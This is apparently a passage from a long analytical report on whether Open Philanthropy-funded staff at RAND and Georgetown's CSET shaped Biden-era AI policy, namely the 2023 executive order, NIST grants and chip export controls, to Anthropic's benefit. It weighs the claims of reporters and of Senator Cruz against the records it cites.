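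The terms probably mattered more than the share. That same October the Gates Foundation committed $13.2 million to RAND, and its *RAND Corporation* (2023) gives the purpose as surveying young Americans and school district leaders about maths. That money paid for a defined study. Open Philanthropy's gave one man more room to use his judgement, which Open Philanthropy already admired and had chosen him for.

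### Alstott's licensing proposal

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. On 19 April 2023 he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed proposal for licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

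Bordelon revealed the email in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday confirmed its contents and said that Alstott wanted the document kept private "because it was not yet final". That may be true, but forty congressional staff are a large audience for a draft, and the companies and researchers who might have objected to it had no chance to.

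The episode also weakens RAND's general assurances. Hiday said that RAND's "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, but it is unclear how they apply to a paper whose author says it is not RAND's. RAND also says, "We do not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes." Yet Alstott was effectively lobbying for a specific policy, and Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

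None of this shows that Alstott was working for Anthropic. The first gift arrived in the same month as the email, so it can hardly have paid for a detailed proposal that forty people had already seen. Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing two months later. It is more likely that Alstott favoured licensing before Open Philanthropy's money reached RAND, and that the money helped people who shared his view to do more.

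### Who drafted the order

Bordelon published his account of RAND and the executive order in December 2023. He had obtained audio of an internal meeting where RAND employees questioned the organisation's work on AI. According to Schreckinger's summary of the reporting, some of them feared that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy. Senator Cruz, citing Bordelon's article, later wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped with it.

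Accounts of how much RAND contributed differ:

- RAND's spokesperson said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, according to Cruz's letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).
- Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* refers to "extensive input from senior RAND personnel".
- Cruz, again relying on Bordelon, wrote that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, above all for section 4, on the safety and security of AI.
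- DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) has RAND "drafting the final documents".

DailyAI's version deserves the least weight because it summarises Politico's reporting and goes further than the other three accounts. Those three can all be true, since an adviser who recommends a provision often sends suggested wording with it. Cruz attributes the drafts to Alstott and his colleagues. His only claim about Matheny is that Matheny said RAND had helped, which leaves open whether Matheny worked on the text himself.

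RAND's modest description of its role may be the more damaging one, because whoever first proposes an idea has often done more to shape a policy than whoever words the final clause. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico, in a passage that Liberty Nation quotes, that RAND had acted as "the initial recommender for key provisions" instead of helping the administration with its own priorities. The researcher thought this turned technical assistance into an "influence operation". Hiday answered that RAND exists to do research and share its expertise with policymakers. Think tanks do this every day, and officials remained free to reject what RAND sent, though how free they were in practice depends on how many other proposals they had.

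### What section 4 required

The order required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping untrained people make biological weapons. Companies had to tell the government about their plans to train such models, how they protected the training from attack, who held the finished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to declare them. The government relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it collect information from industry.

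Until officials wrote a fuller definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

Training a model at the higher threshold of 10^26 operations would have cost roughly $140 million. This assumes that an Nvidia H100, the leading chip in 2023, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The training would then take about 70 million hours of chip time, or five months on 20,000 chips. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at around a fifth of the threshold. The main duty therefore fell on the few companies planning bigger models, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

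Cruz told Matheny that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". This is wrong because a start-up with a small model had nothing to report unless it worked on biology or owned a huge computing cluster.

The argument that licences entrench incumbents through fixed costs and official discretion has little force here, because the order did not require anyone's permission to train or release a model. If the paperwork cost $1 million, it would add less than 1% to the cost of a training run at the threshold, and would hardly deter a competitor who could afford the run. Anthropic's largest rivals had to file the same reports, so the duty did not favour Anthropic over them. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic and these rivals, had already promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about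 risks. Anthropic may have found compliance slightly easier because it was already testing for biological dangers.

The case for a commercial favour is stronger if it rests on what the order might have led to. The reports it required could have given officials the knowledge to run a licensing system later. Section 4 also ordered a consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, and restrictions on those models would have hurt Meta and helped Anthropic. But the order itself did not restrict them, and a benefit that depends on a later decision is weak evidence that the order was a favour.

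The order did not last long enough to show whether it served Anthropic. President Trump rescinded it when he returned to office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Three days after his inauguration, he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The order's reporting requirements had existed for less than 15 months, and most of Anthropic's growth in value came after they ended.

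### Alstott's six recommendations

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and submitted a prepared statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the official hearing record, lists Gregory Allen and Dewey Murdick as the other witnesses. Alstott spoke of existential risks from AI, especially the risk that it might help someone make a biological weapon. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that what he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

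Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in this testimony. That would be the most specific evidence of RAND's influence, but he didn't show that it was true. In his footnote, he tells the reader to compare the testimony with the order, but he doesn't list the six recommendations or name a paragraph that matches any of them. The order runs to more than 30 pages in the Federal Register and covers subjects from immigration to consumer protection, so it can easily contain something that resembles a broad recommendation.

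Section 4 reflects the danger that Alstott stressed. Besides the lower threshold for biological models, it called for screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice a customer trying to assemble a pathogen. But the licences he had promoted in April are missing. Either the White House did not adopt everything RAND's staff wanted, or the staff did not ask for licences in an order because they thought only Congress could create them.

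Even six perfect matches would not show who influenced whom. Alstott may have known by September what the White House was planning, so his testimony could have followed the draft. He and the officials had also recently been colleagues and may have reached the same views together. Comparing dated copies of what RAND sent to the White House with the government's own drafts would show which ideas came from RAND.

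### The House Science Committee's letter

Six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, objected to a more direct relationship between RAND and the government. On 14 December 2023 they wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the White House had assigned to set up an AI Safety Institute. NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they planned to give research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice, but did not mention the plan at a public session two weeks later or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

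The letter did not name either group. Two anonymous sources told Politico that one was RAND, and a footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on biosecurity as a worrying example of work without academic peer review. One source worked on policy for a major technology company, which might have had its own reasons to want RAND kept out. The committee's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny that the letter referred to RAND, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

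The members wrote that AI safety research groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made".

The proposed grants raised a more serious conflict of interest than the executive order did. The institute was going to help decide how to measure the safety of advanced models, including Anthropic's. If RAND had taken part while its president was an Anthropic trustee, someone who helped govern the company would have been running an organisation that helped design tests for the company's models. That would have been a problem even if RAND's research was excellent.

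### Cruz's letter and Matheny's trusteeship

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, ten weeks after his letters to federal agencies about privately paid staff. He asked for a detailed account of RAND's role in the order, the names of everyone there who had worked on it, and a list of RAND's federal grants and contracts on AI and misinformation. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) reports five requests in all. The deadline was 27 September. Democrats controlled the Senate, so Cruz had no power of his own to compel RAND to produce documents.

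Much of Cruz's letter accuses RAND of helping the administration censor social media, which has no bearing on Anthropic. On the commercial charge, Cruz added some relevant ties. Matheny sat on Horizon's board. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had been a director of OpenAI until November 2023, but OpenAI is a rival of Anthropic.

Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This was wrong. A company's charitable arm would spend the company's money on its behalf, but Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz, and it had its own aims, which might or might not suit Anthropic.

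Cruz also relied on outdated information about the trusteeship, citing a September 2023 announcement to describe Matheny as one of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's five members. According to Anthropic's page on the Trust, Matheny stepped down that December to pre-empt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Cruz was therefore wrong that Matheny was a trustee in September 2024, but the relevant date is when Biden signed the order, and Matheny was a trustee then.

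RAND defended the appointment in October 2023 by saying that it had reviewed it for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". This is a good answer to concerns about money, but a person who helps choose Anthropic's directors may come to care about the company's success or to see policy as its leaders do. Matheny's resignation two months later, for the reason Anthropic gave, suggests that RAND's review had set too low a standard.

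### Testing RAND's independence

RAND answers the wider charge by saying that its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever pays for it, as *How We're Funded* puts it. RAND also publishes a list of its funders, which outsiders can check. The list for the 2025 financial year includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, but it does include Coefficient Giving, through a donor fund, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led the 2021 investment round in which Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares. Critics have focused on Moskovitz, but Tallinn's gift raises the same question about a donor's interests.

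Some of RAND's research supports its claim to independence. In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND reported an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some with only the internet. The model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. RAND published this result even though it was inconvenient for anyone who wanted RAND to frighten officials about AI and biology. However, this is a single study, and rules against funder influence should work best for research that goes through review. Alstott's proposal and the advice to the White House went through less formal channels.

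RAND could resolve most of the remaining doubts by releasing records from 2023. Its correspondence with Open Philanthropy would show whether Muehlhauser or his colleagues discussed the executive order or licensing when they made the gifts. The conflict review of Matheny's trusteeship would show whether RAND told him to stay out of work that affected Anthropic, and whether he did so. Other records would show whether the White House asked RAND for help or RAND offered it.

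## Georgetown's CSET, White House staff and chip export controls

Before he ran RAND, Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the government on technology and national security. He and several colleagues joined the Biden administration in 2021 and worked on rules to keep advanced computer chips out of China. Anthropic later campaigned for rules of this kind. Here, unlike in Congress, there is little dispute that people from an Open Philanthropy grantee helped make the policy.

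### Grants that began before Anthropic existed

Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. Muehlhauser investigated the grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, for a total of $101.9 million. CSET announced the August agreement as an increase of $42 million, and press accounts use that figure.

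Open Philanthropy cannot have made the first grant, in January 2019, to help Anthropic, which did not exist until 2021. The AI company closest to Open Philanthropy at the time was OpenAI, where Karnofsky sat on the board. The $8 million grant came at about the time Anthropic's founders were setting up the company. Only the August grant clearly followed Moskovitz's investment. A wish to help Anthropic could in principle have influenced that grant, but it came too late to pay for CSET's earlier work on chip controls. By then Matheny had been in the White House for about five months, and several of the CSET scholars who had argued for the controls were also in government.

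### Who paid Ben Buchanan

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The records show that he used the IPA, the law on borrowed staff, to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on cybersecurity and AI. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

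The claim that a donor paid for a White House official is mostly wrong, because taxpayers bore the cost through the reimbursement. If Buchanan earned $180,000 a year, Georgetown would have been out of pocket by about $15,000 at any time. That money may not have come from Open Philanthropy either, since Buchanan taught at Georgetown and his project began with $2 million from the Hewlett Foundation, according to CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*. Horizon's fellows fit the critics' charge better, because Horizon pays them itself.

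A weaker complaint still holds, which is that Buchanan was on leave from a university whose think tank depended heavily on one donor, and that he might have expected to return there. He told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to the President and senior White House staff. The newspaper reported no breach of those rules and no Anthropic shares held by Georgetown.

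The Examiner also conceded that ties to CSET do not show that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, because donors often back people who already agree with them. This is fair to Buchanan, but the critics still have a point, because the like-minded experts whom a donor has supported are trained, published and available when a new administration needs staff.

### The 2022 controls and the 2025 rule

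The Examiner treated two policies as one. It called the restrictions on selling top-end chips to China one of Buchanan's main achievements, then reported that Anthropic had urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls and that the administration had rescinded "the rule".

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the machines that make them. Exporters needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default. To stop foreign factories from filling the gap, the department also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia could no longer sell China its best AI chips, the A100 and H100. It designed weaker versions for the Chinese market, which the department banned a year later, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts.

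The second policy, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, dates from January 2025 and applied worldwide. It required authorisation for exporting advanced chips and controlled the weights of closed models, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule set how many chips a buyer abroad could import, where the chips could go and how their owners had to secure them. The Trump administration rescinded this rule.

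Buchanan worked on both the 2022 controls and the 2025 rule. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said he belonged to a small White House group that pressed for the 2022 controls. The group included two other CSET alumni, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan. Buchanan said his own view "was always maximalist". Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy. The Examiner, citing the news site Semafor, described Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of Biden's chip restrictions. But in the Semafor article, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, Albergotti (2025) applied those words to the 2025 rule.

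The records of Buchanan's hiring date from around the time of the 2022 controls, while the evidence of Anthropic's approval is from 2025. The 2025 rule came out two and a half years after Matheny left the White House, and the Examiner did not report who employed Buchanan by then.

### Whom the controls helped

Anthropic clearly supports export controls. In its March 2025 letter to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked for stronger protection of American technology. It wanted countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to align their export rules with America's, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The company asked for changes to the 2025 AI diffusion rule but called it "a foundation for further policy development". By late April, Anthropic said in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that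 it "strongly supports" the rule and wanted the government to preserve and strengthen it. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies could overtake America's if Washington left loopholes open.

Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in chip export controls, because a policy that leaves its Chinese competitors shorter of chips protects its sales. Chhabra (2025), by then an Anthropic executive, told the Senate that Chinese laboratories were training models to mimic American ones to "compensate for their deficit in compute".

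The export controls protect OpenAI, Google and Meta in the same way as Anthropic, and give Anthropic no obvious advantage over them. All American buyers might also gain if they got the chips that China would have bought. China supplied 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022. If Nvidia had lost all of that business and sold the same chips elsewhere, its other customers would have had about 27% more to share. The real gain must have been much smaller, because Nvidia's Chinese revenue almost tripled over the next two years. Anthropic would have received only part of that gain, and it had not yet released Claude in October 2022.

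It is easier to argue that the 2025 rule favoured Anthropic over its American rivals. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, contrasted Anthropic's call for tighter controls with the position of Microsoft and Nvidia. Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing power, called the rule "incomprehensible and unworkable" in *America Last* (2025). Limits on foreign data centres cost the companies that build them more than they cost a laboratory that rents its computing power, and Microsoft was OpenAI's chief backer.

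But Amazon and Google, which backed Anthropic, also sell computing abroad. The rule's controls on model weights applied to closed models like Anthropic's and exempted downloadable ones like Meta's. A rule designed to favour Anthropic over Meta would have done the reverse. Anthropic did benefit against Chinese competitors, but any benefit against American ones is speculative.

### The government's reasons

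Officials had reasons for the 2022 controls that did not depend on Anthropic. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that they had justified the policy by the chips' usefulness for nuclear weapons and codebreaking, even before considering very powerful AI. Chivvis (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy*, adds that the Pentagon feared the Chinese military was catching up.

The approach also predates Biden. Trump's first administration restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop a Taiwanese chipmaker from supplying Huawei. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, recommended export controls on China in 2021. The commission was linked to CSET through Matheny, one of its commissioners, but Congress also wanted such measures. Republicans welcomed the 2022 controls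 and asked for more.

CSET's alumni also faced opposition before they got their way. Chivvis describes more than a year of argument inside the government after the White House technology staff settled on their approach in summer 2021. Treasury officials thought China would catch up regardless, and that it was better to keep the country dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Raimondo leaned toward the same view. Biden sided with the advocates of tighter controls. Nvidia, which had far more money at stake in 2022 than Anthropic did, lobbied hard against the controls.

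The AI laboratories may have had some part in the policy. Chivvis reports that the National Security Council used "informal channels to leading frontier AI labs" while it weighed the risks, but he doesn't name the laboratories. If Anthropic was among them, it would matter what the company advised and whether officials told it anything they did not tell its competitors.

Anthropic's founders also influenced the policy through their ideas. Buchanan said that the strongest technical signal he saw came from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves predictably as its developers use more computing power and data. If they hold, a country that cannot buy enough chips will fall behind, which is the premise of the controls. The paper was published before Anthropic existed, and Moskovitz's money had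 no part in its influence. Its theory was neither secret nor eccentric, and anyone at the Treasury could read the paper and disagree with it.

### CSET's independence

CSET spokesperson Tessa Baker told Bordelon for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, although Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. Its director, Dewey Murdick, had said earlier that the funding let researchers choose important topics without short-term deliverables. Both may be true, but the researchers still know who funds them. In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Baker said Open Philanthropy's trust that CSET would pursue its agreed mission was "pretty fundamental to our ability to expand the grant".

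A better test is whether people at CSET ever departed from their funder's views. Baker said some of its researchers stressed the harms of AI systems already in use, the subject critics accuse Open Philanthropy of crowding out, but she did not name any of their work.

When Open Philanthropy announced its first grant to CSET, it complained that national security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority". It warned that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make accidents and arms races more likely, and worried that CSET might prompt premature regulation. Less than four years later, CSET alumni helped write the chip export controls, whose purpose, according to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China.

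This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were carrying out their old funder's programme. Open Philanthropy can't have objected strongly to CSET's direction, though, since it renewed the funding in 2021 after CSET scholars had called for tighter controls. Anthropic later took a position consistent with those scholars' conclusions.

### Later jobs at Anthropic

Some of the officials went on to work with Anthropic. Chhabra is its head of national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Albergotti reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had hired Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, another Biden official, and that Buchanan was advising the company on safety and other matters.

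The Examiner took the words "key architects" from a sentence in which Albergotti also wrote that Buchanan had been working for Anthropic. Its article leaves out his work for the company, which is the most awkward fact about him. Buchanan was one of the main people who wrote the January 2025 rule, and he was working with Anthropic less than five months after it came out. The company had spent part of that time lobbying to keep the rule.

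In 2022 Anthropic was a young company with no product on sale, and it is hard to believe that officials restricted chip exports to China in the hope of a job with the company. By January 2025 it was one of the leading AI companies, and an official leaving the White House could reasonably have seen it as a future employer. But Buchanan had argued in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article that computing power would decide the competition in AI, and Chhabra had made his case for controls while at CSET. Neither needed the prospect of a job to hold these views, and a company that wants export controls will naturally hire people who know how they work.

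Pirate Wires reviewed 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks rather than to Anthropic. Buchanan is now a professor at Johns Hopkins, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. Anthropic has also hired policy staff who had worked for Republicans.

Federal conflict-of-interest law also covers an official's prospective employer once the official is negotiating for a job there. Knowing when Chhabra and Buchanan first discussed work with Anthropic would show whether this restriction was relevant to the 2025 rule.
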